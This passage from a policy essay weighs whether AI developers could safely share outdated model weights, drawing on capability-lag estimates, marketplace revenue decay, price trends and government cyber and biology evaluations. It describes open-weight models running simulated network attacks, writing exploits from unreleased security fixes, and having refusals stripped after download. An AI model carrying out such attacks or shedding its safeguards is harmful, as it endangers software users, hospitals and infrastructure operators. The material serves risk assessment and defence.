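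His main evidence against a sudden catch-up was an unofficial early score on Epoch's index, which put Kimi K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Epoch's September data place it somewhat higher, above Opus 4.7 and just below Opus 4.8. This gives the lag of 4.4 months calculated above, or 4.7 months if measured to the release of the weights, which is closer to his minimum than to his best guess. However, public benchmarks may overstate Kimi K3's capabilities, as they did DeepSeek V4 Pro's, and no government tester has published an overall rating to check them against. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber security.

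Part of the disagreement was about abilities that a single index hides. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, the analyst Max Weinbach said GPT-5.6 Luna was still better and cheaper than Kimi K3, mentioning its sourcing and its lower tendency to make things up. Epoch scores Luna about one point below Kimi K3. Mozilla's comparison helps explain how both could be right. Kimi K3 went straight to the top of a ranking in which developers vote on website code, but it was 92 points behind Fable 5 on a test of professional knowledge work. Under the usual formula for such rankings, that gap means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

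Over a longer period, Epoch's September scores show no steady decline. The following lags are for open-weight models that were the best of their kind when they came out, each measured back to the first closed model with a higher score:

| Open-weight model | Release | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0 |
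| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 |

The seventeen-benchmark analysis, made before Kimi K3 existed, also found that the gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek-R1 and grew afterwards, on both public and private tests. The lag has since fallen from its late-2025 level. CAISI's estimates fell from about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, and Raschka's fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But a lag of about two months is not new, since Llama 3.1-405B was only 71 days behind on Raschka's index in July 2024. The evidence fits a gap that widens and narrows over time better than one that is shrinking toward zero.

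Even if the lag in months stays constant, the difference in ability can grow. Before reasoning models arrived, Epoch's frontier was rising by about 6 points a year, so four months of progress added 2 points. At 14 points a year, four months add 4.7. A recipient of four-month-old weights would therefore be further behind the newest model than it would have been in 2023. That preserves more of the supplier's lead but gives the recipient a weaker substitute for the service it fears losing.

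### Who could have matched it?

A short lag shows that at least one other developer can build a comparable model and is willing to publish it, but the recipient might not have been able to build one itself. Moonshot's success is weak evidence about the research capacity of a small state that has never trained a large model.

How much this matters depends on what the supplier is worried about. If it fears misuse, the recipient's own research ability doesn't matter, because a ministry that could never train Kimi K3.1 Pro can download it. If the supplier fears a new competitor in AI development, a matching foreign model is less reassuring, because the recipient might use the supplier's weights as a base for further training or learn something from them that it could not learn from Moonshot's.

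The lag also depends on where the matching model comes from. On 3 December the best open-weight model from an American developer was Amazon Ergo, whose score Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A government that refuses to run Chinese models therefore faces a lag of about six months instead of three, unless another country it trusts has a better model.

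This difference strengthens the case for sharing old weights. Suppose an American supplier released the weights of a four-month-old closed model roughly as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its rivals could already run the Kimi model, so they would gain little in general capability. An ally that refuses to use Chinese weights would get a better model than any it had been willing to use.

Models that match overall can still differ greatly on a particular task. GLM-5.2 had the general ability of a model from December 2025, but CAISI rated its cyber ability level with Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so its lag was shorter in cyber than in general ability. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the cyber lag for open-weight models as a whole at four to seven months. The lag on a particular task can also be longer than the general one. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Mozilla reports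 89 per cent for the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 per cent for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, released two months later. A supplier that released Gemini's weights because an open-weight model had reached the same overall score could therefore still be giving away an ability that no other published model had.

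## How fast do a model's revenue and the price of its abilities fall?

An old model may remain valuable even if competitors catch up quickly, because customers may stay with it after a better model appears. But customers leave quickly on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, where Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue falls by about 96 per cent in its first year. Market share may be a poor guide to strategic value, but if strategic value fell at the same pace, a supplier could release year-old weights and give up almost nothing.

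### Twelve weeks to lose half the market

OpenRouter resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Customers pay the developer's price plus a small fee and can switch to another model by changing one piece of text in their code. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed OpenRouter's weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of its public rankings. Over that period, its traffic grew from 12 billion to 164 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a week.

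Each version of a model counts as a separate product, since its weights stay the same after release. A version's weekly revenue is the number of tokens it processed multiplied by the listed price, and its revenue share is that amount divided by the revenue of all paid versions. New versions take a few weeks to gain customers, so measurement starts when a version is four weeks old. The sample contains 176 versions with at least 26 weeks of data. Of these, 62 were frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability among the versions on sale when they arrived.

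The median frontier version lost half its share within twelve weeks and three-quarters within twenty. After a year it kept about 4 per cent of its starting share. Other measures of the decline give annual losses between 91 and 97 per cent.

Some versions lost share in steps, while others lost most of it suddenly. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 18 per cent of the market but had less than 1 per cent a year after its launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 per cent of paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks when Anthropic released its successor.

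That second case is unusual, because most of the lost share goes to other companies. On average, newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the share a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 14 per cent, or about a third if customers tend to stay with one developer. With that higher figure, the estimates can add up to more than the whole loss, because the old version gains a little share from other sources. Price cuts explained almost none of the loss. Zhang and colleagues also examined 277 applications that buy from OpenRouter, to check whether old versions were losing share only because the products using them were unpopular. They found that the applications themselves were replacing old versions at close to the rate for the whole marketplace.

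OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who chose a service that makes switching easy. Large companies with negotiated contracts buy elsewhere and probably switch models more slowly. A ministry that has to test and approve each new model would probably be even slower, so the twelve-week figure best describes buyers who can switch easily.

### The decay formula

To explain the decline, Zhang and colleagues use a standard model of how customers choose between products. Leaving out price, speed and other features, a model's share of the market is

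*s* = exp(θ*k*) / Σ exp(θ*k*ₘ),

where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*, *k* is the model's capability, and the sum covers every model on the market, including this one. The number θ (theta) measures how strongly customers respond to capability. Zhang and colleagues measure capability in standard deviations across the models on sale and estimate θ at 2.74, so a model that is one standard deviation better than another gets about fifteen times its share.

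Suppose one model stays as it is while all the others improve by *g* a year. The top of the fraction does not change but the bottom grows, and the model's share shrinks at a rate of

θ(1 − *s*)*g*.

A model's market share decays at a rate equal to customers' sensitivity to capability, times the share of the market held by other models, times the speed at which those models improve. Customers' sensitivity is 2.74, a typical frontier version averages 1.6 per cent of the market in its first year, and the frontier advances by 1.03 standard deviations a year. The rate is therefore 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 ≈ 2.78, which leaves exp(−2.78), or about 6 per cent, of the original share after a year. When Zhang and colleagues instead added up the share that other products had taken, they got a rate of 2.56, so the formula overstates it by about 8 per cent.

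The formula includes how fast other models improve, but not how capable any of them is. Two models with the same θ, *s* and *g* would therefore lose their customers equally fast, even if only one of them could help someone build a weapon. The formula therefore describes positional value well, but the 96 per cent figure does not measure absolute capability.

### Old models last longer in some kinds of work

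The marketplace sorts its traffic into twelve uses, and a frontier version's share of the tokens falls much faster in some uses than in others. The table shows how long that share takes to halve in seven of the twelve.

| Use | Part of all classified tokens | Time for a version's share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
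| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline |

The overall figure of about twelve weeks mainly reflects programming, which makes up half the traffic. Programmers also care most about capability, with a θ of about 3.0, presumably because one bad mistake by a coding agent can waste an afternoon. Across the twelve uses, the formula predicts the measured rates well on average. The clear exception is translation, where the formula predicts that a version's share of the work should fall by about 3 per cent a week, but the share does not fall. Translation customers keep adopting a model through most of its first year, and versions more than a year old still handle 12 per cent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 per cent of programming tokens.

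This pattern helps the case for sharing old weights, because the supplier's loss from sharing can fall faster than the recipient's gain, as the bargain requires. Much of what a government would want from a fallback is closer to translation, legal work and health enquiries than to frontier software development, and customers keep old models longer for those uses. In software, where a supplier may worry about losing its lead, an old model loses its appeal within weeks.

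### A small share of a much larger market

Among the 28 frontier versions in Zhang and colleagues' detailed accounts that were still on sale after a year, revenue in dollars fell much less than market share. The median version had lost about nine-tenths of its share, but the marketplace's total revenue had grown about twelvefold, so the version's own revenue was only 8 per cent lower.

That result depends on the sample and the market. It excludes versions that developers had already withdrawn, which lost share faster. A different definition of the frontier gives a fall of 39 per cent. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew faster than the largest developers' revenue. If the median version's market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent.

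The share is the right measure for an accountant, because growth in the whole market lifts old and new models alike, but the level of use is more informative for a recipient. Developers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale, so roughly steady revenue means that customers were still using the old model about as much as before, while using other models for most of their new work. This is fairly direct evidence that a year-old model remains useful, at least among models that stayed on sale.

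Developers typically announce a version's retirement eleven months after its release and stop serving it sixteen months after release. By the time of the announcement, the median version has earned 88 per cent of its lifetime revenue on the platform. A developer that released a model's weights at that point would risk at most about an eighth of that revenue, a small concern compared with the security questions.

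Handing over the weights has another commercial cost, however, because whoever holds them can sell access to the model. Zhang and colleagues found that when both the developer and outside hosts offer an open-weight model, the developer typically charges 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host. A supplier would want the agreement to forbid resale, or resellers of its old model could undercut its new ones.

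Retirement dates also give recipients a reason unrelated to diplomacy to want the weights. A tax office might spend a year testing a hosted model and then learn that the provider will switch it off in five months. With the weights, the office could keep using the version it had approved.

### What the developer keeps

Spending on a model also pays for things that outlast it, including what Zhang and colleagues list as data, methods, infrastructure and pretrained bases (the general-purpose models that developers post-train into finished products). To estimate how fast this know-how loses value, they looked at 47 occasions when a release pushed its developer ahead relative to the five leading developers. The developer's lead shrank from 0.51 standard deviations in the month of the release to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year.

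Depending on how a jump is defined, the rate is roughly 0.5 to 0.7 a year, which means a lead takes between twelve and seventeen months to halve. A single version's share halves in about eleven weeks at the study's central rate. The estimate for leads is rough, since the 90 per cent interval for the main test runs from 0.17 to 1.42 a year, equivalent to halving times from four years down to six months. Even six months is more than twice as long as a version's share takes to halve.

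On this evidence, a supplier that releases an old version and keeps its know-how gives up the asset that would soon have lost its value anyway. But the two assets can overlap, because developers often build several versions on one pretrained base. A year-old model may therefore share its base with the supplier's newest one. Releasing the older model's weights would then give away part of the longer-lived asset too, and an age limit alone would not prevent this.

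### The falling price of a fixed ability

Old models rarely get cheaper, but the price of their abilities falls because newer models do the same work for less. On OpenRouter, the price of a given level of capability fell by 71 per cent a year. The listed prices of models already on sale, weighted by use, rose by about 11 per cent a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the same trend in another way. They calculated what it cost to run a model through an entire benchmark, multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price on offer at the time. This matters because reasoning models may charge little per token but use far more of them. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For the models that offered the best value at each date, they then estimated how fast the cost of a fixed score was falling:

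| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Software repairs | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

The interval for software repairs is so wide that the cost might not have fallen at all, but the cost clearly fell by a large amount for the other two benchmarks.

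The speed of the price decline also depends on the level of the score. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the lowest band of scores fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, and the cost of reaching the highest band fell by a factor of 31. A supplier deciding about a year-old frontier model would be interested in abilities near the top of the range, which have been getting cheaper fastest. An earlier study by Epoch AI found an even wider range, from 9 to 900 times a year, with 40 times for GPT-4's level on a set of science questions. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to counting all the tokens a model uses, starting in 2024 and including many more models. Epoch AI also warned that its fastest declines were recent and might not continue, and that caution would reasonably apply to the figure of 31 too.

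Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models to find out how much of the fall came from better technology. Many companies can host these models, so they sell for close to what they cost to run. The cost of reaching a fixed score with them fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. After allowing for cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. The cost fell faster for all models together, which suggests that competition also reduced profit margins.

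Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because each new record took larger models and longer reasoning. A small state that received the newest weights might struggle to pay for heavy use of them. If it waited a year, it could get the same ability at a fraction of the price, but usually only from a different model.

Old weights become less expensive to run as chips and hosting software improve, but they miss out on improvements built into newer models. As a rough illustration, suppose a model costs 100 units to run in its first year. If chips get 30 per cent cheaper and nothing else changes, it costs 70 a year later. If the price of its ability has fallen by a factor of five to ten over that year, a new model with the same score costs between 10 and 20. A recipient running the old weights would then be paying several times the going rate.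 It would accept that in an emergency, or if it distrusted every cheaper model, but it would have little reason to run the old weights every day, though they might still be worth buying as insurance.

### Frontier performance on a home computer

Models that cost less to run can also run on smaller machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI examined how far models that fit on a single gaming graphics card lagged behind the frontier. The best consumer card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and had 32 gigabytes of memory. If each weight is compressed to about half a byte, a model with 40 billion parameters takes up around 22 gigabytes, leaving some room for the text it is processing. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models below that size with the best models of any kind.

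The average lag was between six and seven and a half months on two public benchmarks and a composite index. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model called EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 per cent on graduate science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent. The average lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI thinks the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer than its results suggest, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. The LM Arena figure may therefore be the most realistic of the four. It is roughly three times the four-month average that Epoch AI found for open-weight models of any size in early 2026.

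Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes no later estimate of this lag. Other sources show that small models have kept improving since then:

- Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, compared models that run on local machines with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. In April 2024 the best local model's answers to ordinary chat requests were as good or better 28 per cent of the time. By August 2025 the figure was 78 per cent.
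- *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro. It went from 10 to 47 points on Artificial Analysis's index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes.
- Couch (2026), in *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, set laptop models a coding task that three older ones had failed every time. Two new ones succeeded 90 per cent of the time, about as often as the hosted models in the same test.

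Each result has limitations. The laptop scores come from uncompressed models running in data centres, and compression usually lowers scores by a few points. Couch describes the change as four months of progress, but the models that failed came out between March and August 2025 and the ones that succeeded came out in early 2026. The test was also small and was the only one. None of the three results gives a new estimate of the lag behind the frontier, which has also advanced, but they do suggest that Epoch AI's estimate wasn't peculiar to mid-2025. One model in the laptop comparison, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, scores 46 points and would fit on the gaming card, since it takes up only 15 gigabytes when compressed.

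These are all new, small models. Nobody is running a model as large as Kimi K3 on a gaming card. Old frontier weights don't get smaller, and their abilities reach home computers because someone else builds a compact model that can do the same things.

### From market value to strategic value

Revenue share is reasonable evidence of how useful old weights are for commercial competition. If a supplier fears that companies in the recipient state will use its old weights to compete for customers, it can expect most of those customers to prefer a newer model. Revenue share is weaker evidence when the concern is military planning or AI research. OpenRouter's customers abandon an old model because they can buy the new one, but a recipient that the supplier has cut off may have nothing better than the old weights. Their value to that recipient would then have fallen much less than their revenue share.

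Revenue share is even weaker evidence about misuse. Some of an old model's customers move to closed rivals, whose providers can refuse dangerous requests, and Zhang and colleagues don't separate these from open-weight rivals in their breakdown of which versions gained. Low prices for hosted models have the same limitation. The useful market evidence for marginal risk is the cost of running an open-weight model that can do the particular dangerous task, and the hardware it needs.

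By the time a model with a given ability can run on a home computer, far more people have that ability. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models to estimate how large a model must be to reach a given level of performance. The size needed to average 35 per cent on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. Puri worries that rules aimed at large amounts of computing power will miss the people who can now use these small models to do harm. Suppose a hundred organisations could afford a dangerous ability when it first appeared, and a hundred thousand people can run a model with that ability at home two years later. Giving the old weights to one more government would then make almost no difference, but only because so many others already have the ability.

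## Which dangers remain after a model is outdated?

The main objection to relying on depreciation is Nevo's point that a model that can help with a serious attack can still do so after a better one appears. Suppose a model finished in 2026 can break into a water company's control system. Newer models may beat it on every test by 2028, but it will still be able to break in if the company runs the same software.

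The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A frontier target is the most capable models at a given time. A fixed-capability target is a specific level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Preventing serious misuse means controlling a fixed capability, which gets harder as that capability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

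The amount of harm depends on what defenders do in the meantime. The best evidence comes from computer security, where several organisations have measured both how fast the ability to attack spreads and how defenders respond.

### How far open-weight models lag at hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two leading open-weight models on 70 short tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. The easiest 18 tasks suit a technically minded person with little knowledge of security, while the hardest 8 usually need at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

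AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about twenty machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

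Based on both sets of results, AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who waited five months for an open-weight equivalent of Opus 4.5 would have paid about one forty-fifth of the price and avoided monitoring by a provider.

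UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 through the same simulated network later in July. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Even that rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, because ten independent attempts would give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But the testers had given the model a foothold in the network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, some of the failed attempts would probably have alerted somebody.

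Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

### The jump of April 2026

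In April 2026, the most capable models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag came from comparisons with earlier closed models and did not predict how soon open-weight models would match these two. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. If open-weight models had continued along that trend with their usual lag of four to seven months, they would have needed another seven months to match Mythos Preview, or eleven to fourteen in all.

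They seem to have come close much sooner. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Its new hacking skills emerged during post-training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The table compares GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score with those of other models.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April | 41% | CAISI |
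| Mythos Preview (closed) | April, to selected users | 57% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 (closed) | June | 78% | Z.ai, in eWeek |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | 21–24% | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 54% | Z.ai, in eWeek |

Z.ai's figure needs some caution, because developers' own tests have overstated the abilities of open-weight models before and the testers did not all use the same set-up. However, Anthropic's researchers also think that GLM-5.3 has the kind of ability they first saw in Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, describe the model as the arrival of what they had expected five months earlier. Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn people about a free rival, but little reason to exaggerate how close that rival has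 come.

Independent tests are a little less favourable to GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. That lag would place GLM-5.3 just before the April jump if counted back from its release in August, or about level with the jump if counted from October, when Epoch AI published the figure. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading models were still ahead.

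Even an unusually large jump seems to have given closed developers a lead of only about five to seven months. This short lead strengthens the case for releasing old weights, because a year-old model would add little to what hackers could already download, but it doesn't protect the people those hackers attack.

### A head start for defenders

The usual reply is that by the time an ability becomes widespread, defenders have had months to prepare and have stronger models than the attackers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this might be so. They write a model's performance as

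*p* = *f*(*i*),

where *i* is the money spent on training and *f* improves every year as chips and algorithms get better. The improvement has two effects. A given performance costs less to reach, which gives more people access to it, and a given budget buys better performance. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Someone who still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could have trained a better one.

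The developers with the most money tend to reach a dangerous ability first. By the time smaller developers reach it, the large ones have usually moved on to something stronger, which they can use to find and fix flaws before anyone uses a weaker model to exploit them. Pilz and colleagues add two qualifications. If performance in some field has a ceiling, the leaders lose their advantage as they approach it. And some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so heavily that a better model does not help much with defence.

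Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer", and AISI calls much the same thing preparation time. Toner thinks governments should use this time for more than AI tools. They could teach the operators of power grids and water systems what to expect, get the best new models built into widely used security software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more generally that restricting what AI can do is not enough, and that societies also need to be able to adapt to it.

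Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, and researchers can lengthen it by foreseeing the ability sooner, so that preparations start earlier. Releasing weights can shorten it, because anyone who obtains a copy gets the ability without paying for the training. A supplier that hands over its weights before anyone else has matched them gives defenders less time if the weights leak. Once others have matched them, the buffer has already ended, and the remaining question is how well the defenders used it.

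Toner accepts that there might not be enough time to adapt. Several new threats could arrive together, or the operators of critical infrastructure could be very slow to change. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner applies the idea of adaptation only to people misusing AI, and is much less confident that it would protect against an AI system that escaped human control.

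### What defenders did with the time

The months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gave defenders time to adapt. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 well-known organisations exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May.

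Firefox was one of the clearest successes. A single release in April fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and Mozilla's own improvements in steering them and filtering out false alarms.

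It is unclear how much of this depended on having the newest model. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

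The curl result is encouraging for the release of old weights. One of the strongest models available found almost nothing in software that its maintainers had already checked thoroughly, so a weaker model should find even less. New code brings new flaws, but maintainers can check the new code too. An old model should therefore become nearly harmless to a program whose maintainers test each new version with a model at least as good, fix what they find, and get the fixes to users before attackers can learn from them.

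Firefox did not meet the last of these conditions. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's researchers tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used them to produce working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including on preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Chrome without success, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better instructions or a more capable open-weight model.

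The finding counts against the idea that model weights become less dangerous as they age. Published fixes pointed GLM-5.3 to these flaws, so it did not need to have learned about them in training. In principle, the same weights could use a fix published in 2029 in this way if it had not yet reached users. Defenders who use stronger models to find more flaws also publish more fixes, which may reveal more flaws to an old model.

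But software makers can close this opening themselves if, as Ament and colleagues advise, they keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them and then deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which may still be too slow, since the researchers produced each attack in less than two days. If the delay fell to a few hours, attackers with old models would have very little time to act. Anthropic also urges faster updates, after finding that Mythos Preview could build exploits from fixes even for closed-source software. Anthropic's less capable public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off.

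Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall. The Next Web's "Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't" reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. For recipients, such defensive use is a point in favour of release. A government that had lost hosted access could use old weights to check its own software, including code too sensitive to send to a foreign provider. It would find many of the flaws an attacker with the same model could find, though perhaps not those that only a newer model would reveal.

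### Systems that nobody updates

Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Installing an available fix can take time even for careful security teams, because they often have to test an update in case it crashes something, and many updates require them to shut a system down for a while. A critic of open release told The Next Web that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week.

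Machines that control buildings and factories are at even greater risk. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* quotes a warning that cheap open-weight models will do the most damage to these machines. Someone usually monitors and updates office computers, but old security cameras, door controls and heating systems get few updates, and their owners may not know that these devices are connected to the network.

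Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million networed door controllers with a serious flaw. A fix reaches 97 per cent of them within a year, but the owners of the other 30,000 never install it. Better AI models could help the manufacturer write the fix sooner, but they would not protect the 30,000 controllers that never receive it. If owners replace a tenth of the remaining unpatched controllers each year, their number will take more than six years to halve. Most of the value of revocation in the earlier calculation came from small, lasting remainders like this one.

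Free models may already be able to exploit flaws that have been public for years, so releasing old weights probably adds little risk from those flaws. The supplier should worry more about obscure equipment that so far only its own model can break into, because the equipment's owners may never install a fix.

Attackers have begun to use free AI tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. The attack shows that the threat exists outside simulations, but it doesn't show how much more the attackers could do with AI than without it.

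### Biology moves at a different speed

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but biological defences usually take much longer. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccine came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited much longer for doses. Toner suggests defending against biological attacks with measures such as vaccines that work against many strains, stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Most of these would also be slow to put in place, and in four to seven months a government might only have approved funding for some of them.

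Some of the defences would remain useful once they existed. A company that checks its DNA orders properly will turn away a dangerous one whether the customer had help from a 2025 model or a 2030 model. But the defences have to be built first, and a better AI model can't do much to speed up building a vaccine factory. This is why Pilz and colleagues' qualification about biotechnology is important. Defenders might have a much better model than the attackers and still be unable to stop an outbreak in time.

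It is uncertain how much current open-weight models could help an attacker, and published government tests provide far more evidence about their hacking than about their biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. Because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, how often a model refuses matters less than whether its answers are accurate and whether a novice could use them in a laboratory.

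General science tests give indirect evidence of which dangers remain. GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on graduate science questions, against 93 for Mythos Preview, and 75 per cent against 83 on harder problems from science olympiads. Its exploit-writing score was little more than a third of Mythos Preview's, so open-weight models may be closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking. However, the graduate questions are now too easy to separate the best models, and neither science test covers practical laboratory skill.

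In early 2025, OpenAI reported that some of its biology tests of Deep Research, a hosted research tool, put its models close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for this ability had already begun. By December 2025, the best open-weight model had overtaken the closed models of early that year on Epoch AI's general index. The buffer would have lasted less than a year if skill in biology had spread as quickly as general ability, but that is a big assumption.

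To judge whether an outdated model still adds biological risk, its supplier would need to compare it directly with freely available models on biological tasks, with the safeguards removed from all of them. The model's age alone isn't enough. The supplier would also need to be very sure of the result, because a mistake could contribute to a pandemic, whereas most mistakes about hacking risk would do far less damage.

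### Harms that fade and harms that last

Some harms fade because the potential victims upgrade anyway. Pilz and colleagues note that even a small advantage can bring large rewards when models compete directly, as they might in financial trading or a lawsuit. Someone with a year-old model loses that advantage when the other side has a newer one. A spy agency that used old weights against a closely watched network would be at a similar disadvantage if the defenders used the latest models to detect it.

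Flaws in widely used software need continuous work because fixes made in 2026 will not protect code written in 2028. An old model could therefore become more dangerous again if maintainers lost access to good models or could no longer afford to use them. Before releasing a model's weights, a supplier could reduce this risk somewhat by offering software maintainers free use of the model, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and checking that they had fixed the most serious flaws it found.

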